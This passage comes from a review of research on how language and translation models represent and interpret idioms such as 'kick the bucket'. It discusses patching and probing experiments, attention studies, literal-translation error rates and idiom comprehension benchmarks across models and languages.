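| Through "because" | Figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that the direct route mainly carries the literal reading and the route through "because" mainly carries the figurative one. The first conclusion is better supported. On the direct route, replacing the idiom's vectors with figurative ones weakened the literal reading by 0.25, while replacing them with literal ones weakened the figurative reading by only 0.10. At "because", the corresponding reductions were nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.10.

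The paraphrases provide separate evidence about "because". After layer 4, the model's vectors at that word matched a different embedding model's vectors for the figurative paraphrases better than those for the literal ones. The comparison used which idioms were near each other in each set of vectors, so the crowding of the model's vectors should affect it less than it affects raw cosine similarity.

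If the literal reading remains strong at the idiom's own tokens, that could help explain why tests that average those tokens' vectors give poor results. A model could pass the figurative meaning on to later words while the average over "kick", "the" and "bucket" stayed mostly literal. However, all these sentences continue with "because", which usually introduces a reason for the event, and the model might use the two readings differently with other continuations.

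### What context changes

Oh and colleagues also placed a sentence before each idiom to indicate whether its meaning was figurative or literal. For "kick the bucket", the figurative context was "His breath rattled after every step" and the literal one was "The vending machine ate his coins." They kept only the cases in which the context shifted the model's scores in the right direction, so the results describe what happens when the model uses context successfully.

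After a figurative context, knocking out early MLP layers lowered the figurative score by up to 0.62 and raised the literal one by up to 0.66. After a literal context, knocking out the MLP in layer 1 still lowered the figurative score by 0.33. The model apparently began to retrieve the figurative meaning even though the previous sentence supported the literal one.

Later attention layers then seem to correct this. After a literal context, disabling attention in layers 3 to 7 raised the figurative score and lowered the literal one. In another experiment, the researchers kept the queries at the idiom's tokens but replaced the keys and values with those from the opposite context. This shifted the model's interpretation towards that context, mainly when the swap was in layers 2 to 6. With a figurative context, swapping in layer 0 also affected the interpretation, so the model uses some contextual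 information from the start.

The early layers seem to lean towards the figurative reading of these idioms by default. A model with a compositional bias would instead start from the literal meaning and need context to move away from it. This figurative default makes sense if the training text mostly uses the idioms figuratively, as the sentences in MAGPIE do.

### Tracing eight idioms through Gemma

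Gomes studied idioms in Gemma 2 2B with path patching, a finer method that replaces what passes along a single connection between a token and an attention head. For each of eight idioms, Gomes made versions with one word swapped for a similar one, such as "booted the bucket" and "kicked the pail". Gomes then replaced the activity of one connection at a time in the idiom sentence with that connection's activity in an altered sentence.

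Gomes measured how similar the idiom sentence ("He kicked the bucket") was to a sentence stating its meaning ("He died") at layer 4 or 5. Gomes chose the middle of the network because an idiom's meaning might not affect the next word at all. A connection counted as part of the idiom's circuit if replacing it changed this similarity by more than a threshold, usually between 0.004 and 0.008.

Nearly all the important attention between an idiom's words took place in layers 0 to 2. The idiom sentences did not become clearly more similar to their meanings than the altered versions did until layers 3 to 5. Gomes suggests that attention heads write information about the words into the residual stream, where it stays until later layers process it. Most of the important attention came from the idiom's last token, as expected in a model that processes text left to right. After "a piece of", the next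 word might be "paper" rather than "cake", so there is little reason to retrieve the meaning "easy" yet.

Some heads contributed to several idioms. Patching head 0 in layer 2 lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of the eight idioms, but had no measurable effect on "a piece of cake" or "rocket science". As described in the discussion of self-attention, each noun in this head best matched the verb of its own idiom, so the idioms share the head without sharing a common "idiom" signal.

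Function words matter too, though less directly. Gomes found that replacing "the" in "kicked the bucket" with "a" or "this" changed the query at "bucket", which in turn changed its attention to "kicked". Gomes calls this effect augmented reception, because earlier processing of the phrase makes its words more receptive to one another in later layers. It could help a model respond to the fixed form of an idiom, not just to the presence of "kicked" and "bucket".

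Gomes left out the processing within each token, including the MLP layers, so the experiments show how the network combines an idiom's words but not how it turns them into a meaning. Oh and colleagues' MLP knockouts partly fill this gap. The two studies used different models, measures and interventions, so their agreement that the first few layers matter most is fairly convincing. How far the result extends is less certain, because the models are small by current standards, most of the idioms are well known, and Gomes selected idioms that the model visibly recognised. With a rare idiom, the network might fail at the attention stage, the MLP stage or both, and these experiments don't show which.

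### What attention weights show

Other researchers have recorded attention weights without changing anything in the network. In *How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?* (2023), Tian, James and Son compared sentences containing 838 English idioms with literal sentences in BERT, multilingual BERT and DistilBERT. In all three models, a word in an idiom received less attention from the rest of the sentence than the same word used literally, such as "bush" in "Don't beat around the bush" compared with "There's a small bush in the garden." The researchers took this as support for the theory that people process an idiom as a single unit.

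Sentence length might explain some of the difference, since the idiomatic and literal sentences were unrelated and could differ in length. The attention weights from each token add up to 1, so each word in a longer sentence tends to receive less attention.

The same study's similarity results seem to conflict with the intervention results about depth. For each idiom sentence, the researchers ranked all the spelt-out meanings by similarity. The correct meaning ranked highest in layer 10 of BERT's 12 layers and in layer 5 of DistilBERT's 6. But the layer where two sentences' representations are most similar need not be the one that computed the idiom's meaning. Early layers may add the meaning while later ones combine it with the rest of the sentence.

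The similarity measure also compared the sentences position by position, so if an idiom and its paraphrase had different lengths, the words after them did not line up. For example, "today" is the sixth word in "I'm feeling under the weather today" but the fourth in "I'm feeling unwell today". Later layers might look better partly because their vectors depend less on the exact word at each position.

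*Attention on Multiword Expressions* (Zaitova, Hirak et al., 2025) measured attention to idioms in BERT-type models for six languages and found that it peaked in different layers. Before fine-tuning, attention from the rest of the sentence to the idiom was highest in layer 1 of the English and Russian models, layer 3 of the German and Polish ones, layer 4 of the Ukrainian one and layer 12 of the Dutch one. Fine-tuning for tasks such as topic classification moved some of these peaks, and in Russian it mostly reduced attention to idioms. The paper compared idioms with grammatically unusual fixed expressions such as "all the same", but not with ordinary literal phrases, so it's unclear which patterns are specific to idioms.

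Even a clear attention pattern would be weak evidence about where a model computes meaning. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes earlier research showing that attention weights don't reliably indicate what a model's decisions depend on. A head can give a word a large weight but copy little useful information from it, or later layers may not use what it copied. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, replacing the attention pattern alone had a negligible effect, while replacing the values that attention carried had a large one.

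### A general signal for metaphor

In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) looked for a signal shared by all metaphors in seven models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry". When a model had to label such sentences as literal or metaphorical, patching at the full stop had a strong effect in the middle layers, around layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

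Li and colleagues then subtracted the average vector for literal sentences from the average for metaphorical ones. Adding or subtracting this difference corrected between 54% and 88% of the wrong labels, depending on the model. It could also change how a model explained a word. Llama 3.1 8B had explained "icy" in a sentence about pavement as "extremely cold and slippery", but with the vector added it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly".

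This general signal is compatible with Gomes's finding that each idiom has its own query-key match. To label a sentence as metaphorical, a model only needs to detect that some word isn't literal, but to interpret "kick the bucket" or "hit the sack", it needs the particular meaning of that idiom. The labelling task may also explain why the signal appears later than idiom meanings, since the model has to judge the whole sentence. Li and colleagues removed idioms from their noun examples, so it's still unclear whether models use the same signal for conventional idioms.

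## Why do translation models render idioms word for word?

Translation models learn to translate individual words early in training and idioms later, if at all. In a 2022 study of seven language pairs, dedicated translation models rendered about four in five figurative idioms word for word. Large language models do this less, although GPT-4.1 still often did it with Moroccan Arabic idioms.

Translation is a revealing test because the output is usually either literal or figurative. A vector for "kick the bucket" can contain both "bucket" and "die", so its interpretation is open to dispute, but a Dutch translation normally contains a word for only one of them. Even a figurative translation doesn't prove that the model represents the idiom's meaning. The model may have memorised the Dutch phrase that goes with the English one, much as GPT-2 can complete an idiom from memory.

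### How often idioms come out literally

Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, ran existing translation models on about 37,000 English sentences from MAGPIE, covering 1,482 idioms. MAGPIE has no reference translations, so they labelled each output by checking for a literal translation of a keyword, usually a noun in the idiom. If the output contained one, they counted it as word for word, and otherwise as a paraphrase. For example, the Dutch for "by heart" is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"), so an output containing "hart" ("heart") counted as word for word.

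| Target language | Figurative uses, word for word | Literal uses, word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 80% | 95% |
| German | 80% | 94% |
| Swedish | 76% | 92% |
| Danish | 82% | 95% |
| French | 81% | 93% |
| Italian | 80% | 91% |
| Spanish | 76% | 93% |

The models paraphrased 18% to 24% of the figurative uses and only 5% to 9% of the literal ones, so they did treat the two differently. But the first column is not an error rate, because some idioms can be correctly translated word for word ("hand in hand" is the same in Dutch) and a paraphrase can be wrong. The labels are also imperfect, since one speaker of each language checked a sample and agreed with 75% to 88% of the labels for paraphrased figurative idioms.

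An appendix to the study allows a better estimate for Dutch. Dankers and colleagues took up to 500 exact matches of each idiom from the model's training data and labelled their Dutch translations in the same way. Of these translations, 46% contained a literal keyword, partly, no doubt, because some of the matches were literal uses. Where the training data had a paraphrase, the model still translated word for word in 51% of cases. So in about 28% of all matches (0.54 × 0.51), the model translated word for word even though its training data had a paraphrase of the same sentence. That is a lot, and the rate is probably higher for MAGPIE, which gives more weight to rare idioms.

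The seven models also differed in which idioms they paraphrased, with more overlap between models whose target languages were closely related. All seven have the same architecture and translate from English, so the target language and its training data must affect which idioms a model translates literally. Related languages often share idioms, which would explain some of the overlap.

### What changes when the model paraphrases

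In these models, as in BART, an encoder reads the source text and a decoder writes the output. The decoder gets information from the encoder through cross-attention. This works like self-attention, except that the queries come from the translation so far while the keys and values come from the encoder's vectors.

Dankers and colleagues compared cases where the models paraphrased a figurative idiom to cases where they translated a literal use word for word. In the encoder, the words of the paraphrased idioms attended more to one another and less to their context. When translating an idiom's noun, the decoder attended less to the English noun and more to the marker at the end of the English sentence, which carries little information about any particular word. The researchers therefore suggest that the decoder takes little from the source at this point and produces the paraphrase much as a language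 model would. They found these patterns in all seven languages.

Attention weights alone are weak evidence, so the researchers also blocked attention to one word at a time and measured how much the other words' vectors changed. When an idiom was used figuratively, blocking its noun changed the vectors of its other words more than in literal use, and blocking a noun in the context changed the idiom's vectors less. This supports the view that the encoder groups the words of a figurative idiom more tightly.

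However, the grouping seems more closely tied to whether the model paraphrases an idiom than to whether the idiom is used figuratively. When Dankers and colleagues kept only idioms in their standard form, only the figurative uses that the model paraphrased had consistently more internal attention than literal ones. This may mean that the encoder groups the idioms it has learned and handles the rest like any other phrase.

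### Amnesic probing

To test whether the encoder's vectors cause the paraphrase, Dankers and colleagues used amnesic probing, which removes a specific kind of information from a network's vectors and checks whether the output changes. They first trained a linear classifier to tell figurative idioms that the model would paraphrase from those it would translate word for word. If w is the classifier's list of weights, the method replaces each vector h with

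h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w.

Now w · h′ = 0 for every vector, so this classifier can no longer separate the two groups. In the toy example from the discussion of self-attention, a classifier that used only the "die" coordinate would have w = (0, 0, 1), and the method would turn (0.5, 1.5, 1) into (0.5, 1.5, 0). The same information may still be available to a second classifier in another direction, so the researchers repeated the step with 50 classifiers. They then removed all 50 directions from the idiom's vectors, from the encoder's input up to its fourth layer, while the model translated sentences that it had previously paraphrased.

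The next table gives the share of paraphrases that turned into word-for-word translations, averaged over idioms. The last column is a control that used classifiers trained to predict whether an idiom's words were common or rare.

| Target language | Paraphrase information removed | Word-frequency information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36% | 34% |
| German | 33% | 33% |
| Swedish | 27% | 27% |
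| Danish | 32% | 27% |
| French | 37% | 30% |
| Italian | 39% | 34% |
| Spanish | 40% | 30% |

In Dutch, for instance, the model had translated "we don't see eye to eye" as a phrase meaning "we don't agree with each other". After the intervention, it wrote "we zien geen oog tegen oog", literally "we see no eye against eye". The rest of the translation usually changed little.

The control was nearly as effective, averaging 31% against 35%, so most of the effect may have nothing to do with information specific to paraphrasing. The control isn't perfect, because word frequency could be related to which idioms a model paraphrases. Dankers and colleagues take the control's success as a sign that idiomatic translations are brittle, which seems right. Disturbing the encoder's vectors can easily turn a figurative translation into a literal one. Oh and colleagues saw a similar shift in Llama when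 they disabled its early layers.

The paper also claims a causal connection between paraphrasing and attention, since the intervention made the idiom's words attend less to one another and more to their context. This claim is harder to accept because the intervention changed the attention and the translation together, and either change could be a side effect. About two thirds of the paraphrases also survived the intervention, so the models must have produced them on some other basis.

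### The rise and fall of literal translation

The models in that study had finished training, whereas Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language*, trained English–Dutch models from scratch and tested them at ten points during training. They did five training runs each with about 1 million, 8.6 million and 69 million sentence pairs. They tested 20 idioms that occurred at least 200 times in the full data and were translated non-literally there more than 80% of the time.

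Training went through the same three phases with every amount of data. At first the models mostly produced strings of common Dutch words, which were neither literal translations nor paraphrases. Literal translations then rose to a peak, and declined as the models memorised the right translations. The rates of literal translation below are averages of the peaks that the paper lists for each idiom.

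| Test sentences | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million pairs | 69 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, from templates | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| Longer, partly from templates | 81% | 81% | 78% |
| Natural | 69% | 67% | 68% |

The amount of data hardly affected the height of the peak, but it did affect the decline. The models with the least data were still the most literal when training ended. An idiom with 200 occurrences in the full data would have only about three in the smallest set, which leaves little to memorise. The rate also tended to fall further from its peak for idioms with more occurrences, with a correlation of about 0.55.

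How often idioms were translated word for word varied widely. In natural sentences, the rate peaked at about 90% for "by heart" and 92% to 95% for "out of the blue", but never got above 22% for "come to terms with". The keyword method probably inflates some of these figures, because it counts a copied keyword as literal even when the result is a normal Dutch phrase, as with "in tandem".

The peak is good evidence that the models were generalising from single words. Fewer than 20% of the translations they had seen for these idioms were literal, so a model that imitated those translations would not have reached 68%. The models must have applied what they had learned about "heart" in other sentences to "by heart".

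It is less clear whether this amounts to a bias toward composition, because the greater frequency of literal uses would lead to the same errors. A model without such a bias could make the same mistake with a single word that has a rare second sense, using the common translation until it had seen enough examples of the rare one. Comparing idioms with such words would help separate the two explanations.

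The same models also failed tests that a strictly compositional system would pass. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes joined two unrelated sentences with "and", then replaced the first one. With natural sentences and the full training data, the translation of the second sentence stayed the same only 47% of the time. Swapping synonyms or spelling variants, such as "doughnut" and "donut", left the whole translation unchanged in 63% of natural sentences. Some of these changes are harmless, because a sentence can have several good translations, but they show that the models don't build each phrase from its own words alone. In her thesis, *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing* (2025), Dankers describes the transformer as both too compositional and not compositional enough.

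The usual rule for when to stop training may also stop it before a model has finished learning idioms. The researchers stopped when the models no longer improved on BLEU, a standard score for how many words and word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Dankers points out that the memorisation of idioms doesn't level off at the same time as BLEU.

### Context and pretraining

In a further test, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes surrounded each idiom with ten random words, and the model translated nearly all of the idioms literally. It translated "out of the blue" as "uit het blauwe", a mistake it rarely made in real sentences by the end of training. The model evidently hadn't stored the idiom as a fixed unit with one translation, because the figurative translation depended on a suitable context. This complicates the attention results, in which paraphrased idioms interacted less with their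 context. Perhaps a small amount of information from the context is enough to trigger a paraphrase. The random words could also have disrupted the model in other ways, because they are such unusual input.

*Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation* (Baziotis, Mathur and Hasler, 2022) studies how pretraining affects literal translation errors. It measures them with the literal translation error rate, which improves on keyword matching by using a reference translation.

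1. Look up every word of the idiom in a bilingual dictionary and list its translations.
2. Drop a word's whole list if any item on it appears in the reference translation, since a literal rendering of that word is then acceptable.
3. Count an error if the model's output contains any word on the remaining lists.

Suppose the French reference for "a piece of cake" is "un jeu d'enfant" ("a child's game"). The method drops "un" from the list for "a" because the reference contains it. "Gâteau" stays on the list for "cake", so an output with "un morceau de gâteau" counts as an error. The method can wrongly count an error if "gâteau" correctly translates another word in the sentence.

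Baziotis and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch on about 2 million English–French sentence pairs with mBART, which was already pretrained on untranslated text in many languages. They trained each model without sentence pairs containing the test idioms, then with 1,327 such pairs, and then with those pairs repeated 20 times. Each cell below gives the literal error rate, followed by the share of the reference translation's words for the idiom that the model also used.

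| Model | No idiom pairs | 1,327 idiom pairs | Same pairs, 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 56.3% / 26.8% | 44.8% / 31.7% | 37.1% / 32.3% |
| mBART | 48.4% / 29.1% | 40.8% / 33.3% | 28.9% / 32.9% |

Pretraining reduced literal errors even when the model had never seen a translation of the idioms. The models with and without pretraining have the same architecture (though not the same vocabulary), so much of the difference must come from what they had learned. A few examples had a larger effect than pretraining.

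The second figure in each cell, the overlap with the reference, shows that a model can make fewer literal errors without translating idioms better. Repeating the idiom pairs cut mBART's literal error rate from 40.8% to 28.9%, but the overlap didn't improve. When the training data had no idiom pairs, replacing a tenth of the English words with random ones during training lowered the literal error rate to 36.5%, but also lowered the overlap from 29.1% to 26.0%. Baziotis and colleagues suspect that the model relied less on the source sentence and made more things up.

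They also replaced the encoder's vectors for an idiom with vectors computed without the surrounding sentence. mBART's translations became considerably worse, while those of the model trained from scratch barely changed. The model trained from scratch, which translated more literally, therefore made less use of context, which is consistent with the random-word test. This result is compatible with that of Dankers, Lucas and Titov, who compared different sentences within one model. Pretraining may teach a model to use context in general, and the model may still need the least context for the idioms it has learned best.

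### Large language models

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reviews two comparisons from 2023 that found large language models translate less literally than dedicated translation models, particularly in sentences with idioms. Large language models are also transformers and nearly always use subword tokenisers, so neither feature is enough to explain why the dedicated models were so literal. The two kinds of model differ in many other ways, including size and training data, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

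Literal translation is no longer the main problem for Chinese idioms. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had native speakers judge 900 English translations of Chinese idioms by nine systems. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. Of the 900 translations, 452 had some fault, but the judges labelled only 90 as literal, while 128 were simply wrong and 105 left out part of the idiom. Google Translate was more literal, with 36% of its translations of social media posts labelled that way. Each system translated only 25 texts from each type of source, so percentages for a single type are rough.

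Results differ for Moroccan Arabic. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti et al. (2026) checked 100 translations of figurative language from each of three models. They marked 43 of GPT-4.1's translations as literal and 7 as shifting the meaning in some other way. Atlas-Chat-9B, a smaller model built for Moroccan Arabic, had 41 literal translations. The smallest model, with 590 million parameters, had 18, because 59 of its outputs were invented text with little relation to the source. This resembles the training curves, where models first produce unrelated words, then translate literally, and later translate the idiom correctly.

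*G-IdiomAlign* (2026) is a multiple-choice test in which models pick an idiom's equivalent in another language. Their most common wrong answer was a literal translation, especially when the target language had little training data. When the target was Chinese, more of the errors came from options that shared some words with the right answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 made fewer literal errors when it could reason before answering, but even with reasoning, these remained the most common kind of error for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Because the test offers a literal translation as an option, it may overstate how often a model would write one unprompted.

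For languages with still less data, idiom errors are hard to separate from a general failure to translate. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) passes texts through chains of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the test, met the quality threshold about 97% of the time with widely used languages but 59% with African and South American ones. The next-best model reached only 32% with African and South American languages. Reasoning often made translations worse in this test, especially of informal text, so its benefit in *G-IdiomAlign* may not carry over to free translation. Newer models have since overtaken most of those in these studies, so current error rates could well be lower, at least for major languages, but nobody seems to have repeated the idiom tests on the newer models.

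Automatic scoring may contribute to the literal translation of idioms. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested programs that grade a translation without a reference translation. They paired English sentences with a literal and an idiomatic translation in nine languages. For "when pigs fly", the idiomatic French version means "when hens have teeth", while the literal one refers to flying pigs. Most of the 21 systems, especially the older and smaller ones, gave the literal translations higher scores. Only the two larger versions of Google's MetricX-24 and the largest Gemma 4 model in the test consistently scored the idiomatic ones higher. Developers use such scores to select example translations and to choose among a model's candidate outputs, so a biased score could lead them to discard the idiomatic version even when the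 model has produced it.

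## What predicts which idioms a model gets right?

Recent language models know the meanings of most common idioms in widely used languages. They do better when they can complete the idiom from memory, when its meaning is easier to guess from its words, and when a sentence supplies context. A compositional bias would predict that models do worse on idioms that are harder to guess, but so would any reader who had to guess at an unfamiliar idiom. The newest models in these tests mostly err by giving the figurative meaning of a phrase that someone has used literally, whereas a compositional bias should make them take idioms too literally.

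### From GPT-3 to GPT-5.2

In 2022, GPT-3 scored 50.7% on Zeng and Bhat's questions about 75 idioms, which ranged from common to rare. That may have been no better than guessing, which would have scored about 50% if most of the questions offered two possible answers, as four of the five printed ones do. Only some of the printed errors look like literal readings. GPT-3 suggested a slaughterhouse as the workplace for someone who wants to kill two birds with one stone, but it also chose "making progress" over "lost" for someone "all at sea" with a maths assignment, which isn't a literal reading.

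Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, built a much larger test from 64,660 idioms in six languages. Models had to pick each idiom's meaning from five options. Each question appeared three times with the options in a different order, and an answer counted only if the model was right all three times, so random guessing would score below 1%. GPT-4o scored 91% in English and Chinese, 88% in German and 72% to 73% in Korean, Arabic and Turkish. DeepSeek-V3 did better in Chinese (96%) and Arabic (76%). GPT-4o may have had a slight advantage because it or its smaller version helped edit or translate the definitions in every language except Turkish.

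*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in 18 languages and dialects other than English, in which models chose an idiom's meaning from four options without any context. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% and GPT-5.2 scored 89%, though newer models have since replaced both. Even in the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Sundanese, they averaged 93% and 84% respectively. Native speakers had picked common, familiar idioms, so scores on rare ones are probably lower. In *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?* (2026), the best score was 76%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it fell to 55% on questions with several right answers.

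### Recalling a meaning or working it out

Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether models remember idioms or infer what they mean. To test memory, they gave a model everything but the last word, as in "every cloud has a silver", and checked whether it could supply "lining". They left out idioms whose last word the model could predict from a fragment. In a separate test, they added an example sentence to the multiple-choice question. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the meaning. (The Arabic idioms had no example sentences.)

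| Language | Idioms it could complete | Idioms it couldn't complete | No example sentence | With example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| German | 92% | 86% | 88% | 95% |
| Chinese | 93% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Korean | 83% | 73% | 76% | 92% |
| Arabic | 81% | 74% | – | – |
| Turkish | 86% | 72% | 71% | 91% |

In all six languages, all four models were more likely to understand an idiom if they could complete it, though the gap was often modest. GPT-4o still understood 90% of the English idioms it couldn't complete. Completion is a narrow test of memory, since a model may have learned what an idiom means without ranking its exact last word first. The idioms a model can complete probably also appeared most often in its training data, so the gap may reflect overall exposure to the idiom.

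The test results don't show which models have memorised more idioms. Aya-Expanse, a model with 32 billion parameters, appeared to have memorised 80% of the English idioms and GPT-4o 67%. But Aya-Expanse was counted as having memorised an idiom if the right word was among its five most likely predictions, while GPT-4o had to produce the word in at least one of five attempts.

An example sentence helped most in the languages where the models got the fewest idioms right without one. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points in Korean and 19 in Turkish, and Qwen2.5-32B's Turkish score from 37% to 69%. The models can evidently infer a meaning from context. They may be able to do so without the idiom, because an answer option can fit the sentence regardless of the idiom's words. Zeng and Bhat's classifier likewise did well at telling literal from figurative uses without the idiom in its input.

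Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. QwQ-32B, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training in reasoning, beat the original in all six languages. Prompting Qwen2.5 to think step by step helped only in Korean and Turkish and lowered its scores in the other four. Reasoning may mainly help with idioms that a model doesn't already know, which would partly explain these results.

Almheiri and colleagues tried to separate memory from reasoning inside two small models. They subtracted the average vector for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions, then added the difference to the residual stream to encourage reasoning, or subtracted it to encourage recall. Both changes raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. It would be odd for opposite changes to help equally. The researchers also picked the best layer separately for every language, task and direction,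 and that selection alone could produce gains this small.

### Are opaque idioms harder?

Opacity did predict errors in Kim and colleagues' test. They showed each model an idiom with its definition and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how far the meaning followed from the words. In all 24 combinations of model and language, the model gave higher average ratings to idioms it had answered correctly than to those it had got wrong. In English, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.69 for the idioms it got right and 2.09 for the ones it got wrong, while Qwen2.5's averaged 2.40 and 1.68. Kim and colleagues concluded that the models partly work out idioms from their parts.

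That may be right, but the ratings came from the same models that answered the questions. A model that has learned an idiom's meaning well might rate its words as more closely connected to that meaning. The choice of wrong answers also made opaque idioms harder. Two of the four wrong options were other idioms' definitions that resembled the tested idiom's wording. A transparent idiom's correct definition resembles its wording too, but for an opaque idiom, the wrong definitions may match the wording better than the correct one does.

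Even a clear effect of opacity would be weak evidence of a compositional bias, because guessing could also produce it. Someone who has never heard "paint a rosy picture" can guess from "rosy" that it means describing a situation optimistically, but nobody could guess "die" from "kick the bucket". A reader who knows some idioms and guesses the rest will therefore make more mistakes on the opaque ones. If models also have a compositional bias, they should keep misreading opaque idioms even after encountering them many times. Testing this would require sorting idioms by both opacity and exposure together, but Kim and colleagues analysed recall and opacity separately.

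Mi and colleagues found that people tend to rate frequent idioms as less decomposable, meaning that the individual words contribute less to the figurative meaning. If models handle idioms better when they have seen them more often, this frequency could hide part of the difficulty that low decomposability causes.

### Choosing between two readings

A model that always gave the figurative meaning would do well on any test that left out literal uses. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, tested whether models use context to choose between the literal and figurative readings. In the MAGPIE dataset, most literal uses alter the phrase, as in "he kicked the tin bucket", so a model could spot them from the wording. Their dataset, DICE, keeps the wording of each idiom the same in both uses. One sentence is a warning to carpenters not to sand "against the grain",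 and another is about a decision that "went against the grain". DICE has 2,066 sentences, half of them literal, covering 402 idioms. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and linguists removed those in which the figurative meaning was still possible.

The models had to label each use as literal or figurative. The fifth column gives the strictest score, the share of idioms for which a model labelled every sentence correctly. The last column is calculated from the overall accuracy, a, as explained below.

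| Model | Accuracy | All figurative uses right | All literal uses right | Every sentence right | Expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 88% | 79% | 80% | 60% | 53% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 87% | 82% | 73% | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 69% | 71% | 49% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 83% | 44% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 70% | 93% | 25% | 22% | 16% |

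Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi took the drop from accuracy to the strictest score as a sign that models rely on shallow cues and don't really use context. But any model that makes occasional errors will show such a drop. Each idiom has about 5.1 sentences on average (2,066/402), so if errors fell at random, a model with accuracy *a* would get every sentence right for about *a*^5.1 of the idioms. All five models did slightly better than that, so their errors seem to cluster on certain idioms, though the calculation is rough because the number of sentences per idiom varies.

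The drop is therefore weak evidence about understanding, and the accuracy itself is better evidence. It's well above the 50% expected from guessing, and since the idiom is worded the same in both uses, the models must have used the rest of the sentence. But they may have used its length and style as well as its meaning, because the figurative sentences came from existing texts and averaged 28 words, while GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, which averaged 15.

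The weaker models strongly favoured the figurative reading. Llama 2 recognised all the figurative uses of 93% of the idioms but all the literal uses of only 25%. The largest Llama 3.1 model and GPT-4o were about equally good at both. Newer results from Almheiri and colleagues make it doubtful that the preference for figurative readings disappears as models improve.

In the main test, the model reads a sentence or short conversation that uses the idiom, then answers "What does the phrase mean?" The four options are the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy on figurative uses, followed by accuracy on literal ones.

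| Model | Chinese, Japanese, Russian | Indonesian, Vietnamese, Emirati Arabic | Twelve languages with less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% / 35% | 97% / 77% | 87% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% / 40% | 99% / 72% | 95% / 53% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97% / 44% | 96% / 72% | 76% / 53% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79% / 67% | 58% / 81% | 36% / 60% |

The literal meaning was always among the options, yet GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never chose it when the use was figurative. A strong compositional bias should have produced many such errors. These models instead failed on literal uses, and they did worst in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, where they were most accurate on figurative meanings. Only Mixtral, an older model that was correct on the meanings of far fewer idioms, did better on literal than figurative uses in most languages.

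When Almheiri and colleagues removed the context and offered only the two correct meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative one more often than the literal one by 79 percentage points. The gap was 55 points for GPT-5.2, and Mixtral chose the two about equally often. Oh and colleagues' experiments also suggest a bias toward the figurative meaning, since the early layers of Llama retrieved it even after a literal context.

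Some of the literal questions were flawed, but their wording can't fully explain the models' errors. The researchers wrote the answer options to fit the conversations, so the literal option didn't always match the separate sentences, especially the Japanese ones. The question could also seem to ask for the phrase's usual meaning. Even so, native speakers who answered a tenth of the questions in nine languages averaged 94%, compared with 81% for the better of the two commercial models in each language. Russian speakers scored 99%, and the better commercial model scored 65%.

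In DICE, models judge directly whether a use is literal, which may explain why large models looked more balanced there. A model might recognise a literal use when asked about it but still give the figurative meaning when asked what the phrase means. The tests also used different models and languages, so this explanation is a guess.

### Frequency can help one reading and hurt the other

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi counted how often each DICE idiom occurs in a web collection of 52 billion words. For 9 of their 13 models, they found no consistent relation between frequency and accuracy. This was because, as frequency rose, the models tended to get better at recognising literal uses and worse at recognising figurative ones, and the two effects cancelled out.

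Sharara and Abi Akl describe the reverse for a RoBERTa classifier, which sometimes labelled literal uses of frequent idioms as figurative. They call this bias mild and inferred it from looking at errors.

The disagreement may come from what the counts measure. A count for "hit the road" includes bullets hitting a road as well as people setting off on a journey. Some phrases are frequent because people often use them literally, so it is sensible for a model to read them literally by default, while others, like "behind closed doors", are frequent because people use them figuratively. Separate counts of literal and figurative uses would probably predict a model's errors better than the total does. Translation models give clearer evidence that exposure helps, since by the end of training they translated frequent idioms less literally than rare ones.

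The Llama models in DICE were also more accurate on sentences that they gave a higher probability, particularly literal ones. In the Flan-T5 models, the relation was negative or negligible.

### Do models learn decomposable idioms differently?

Mi and colleagues followed two OLMo models through training. They compared each sentence containing an idiom with its paraphrase and tested whether the idiom's frequency, predictability and decomposability affected how similar the two were.

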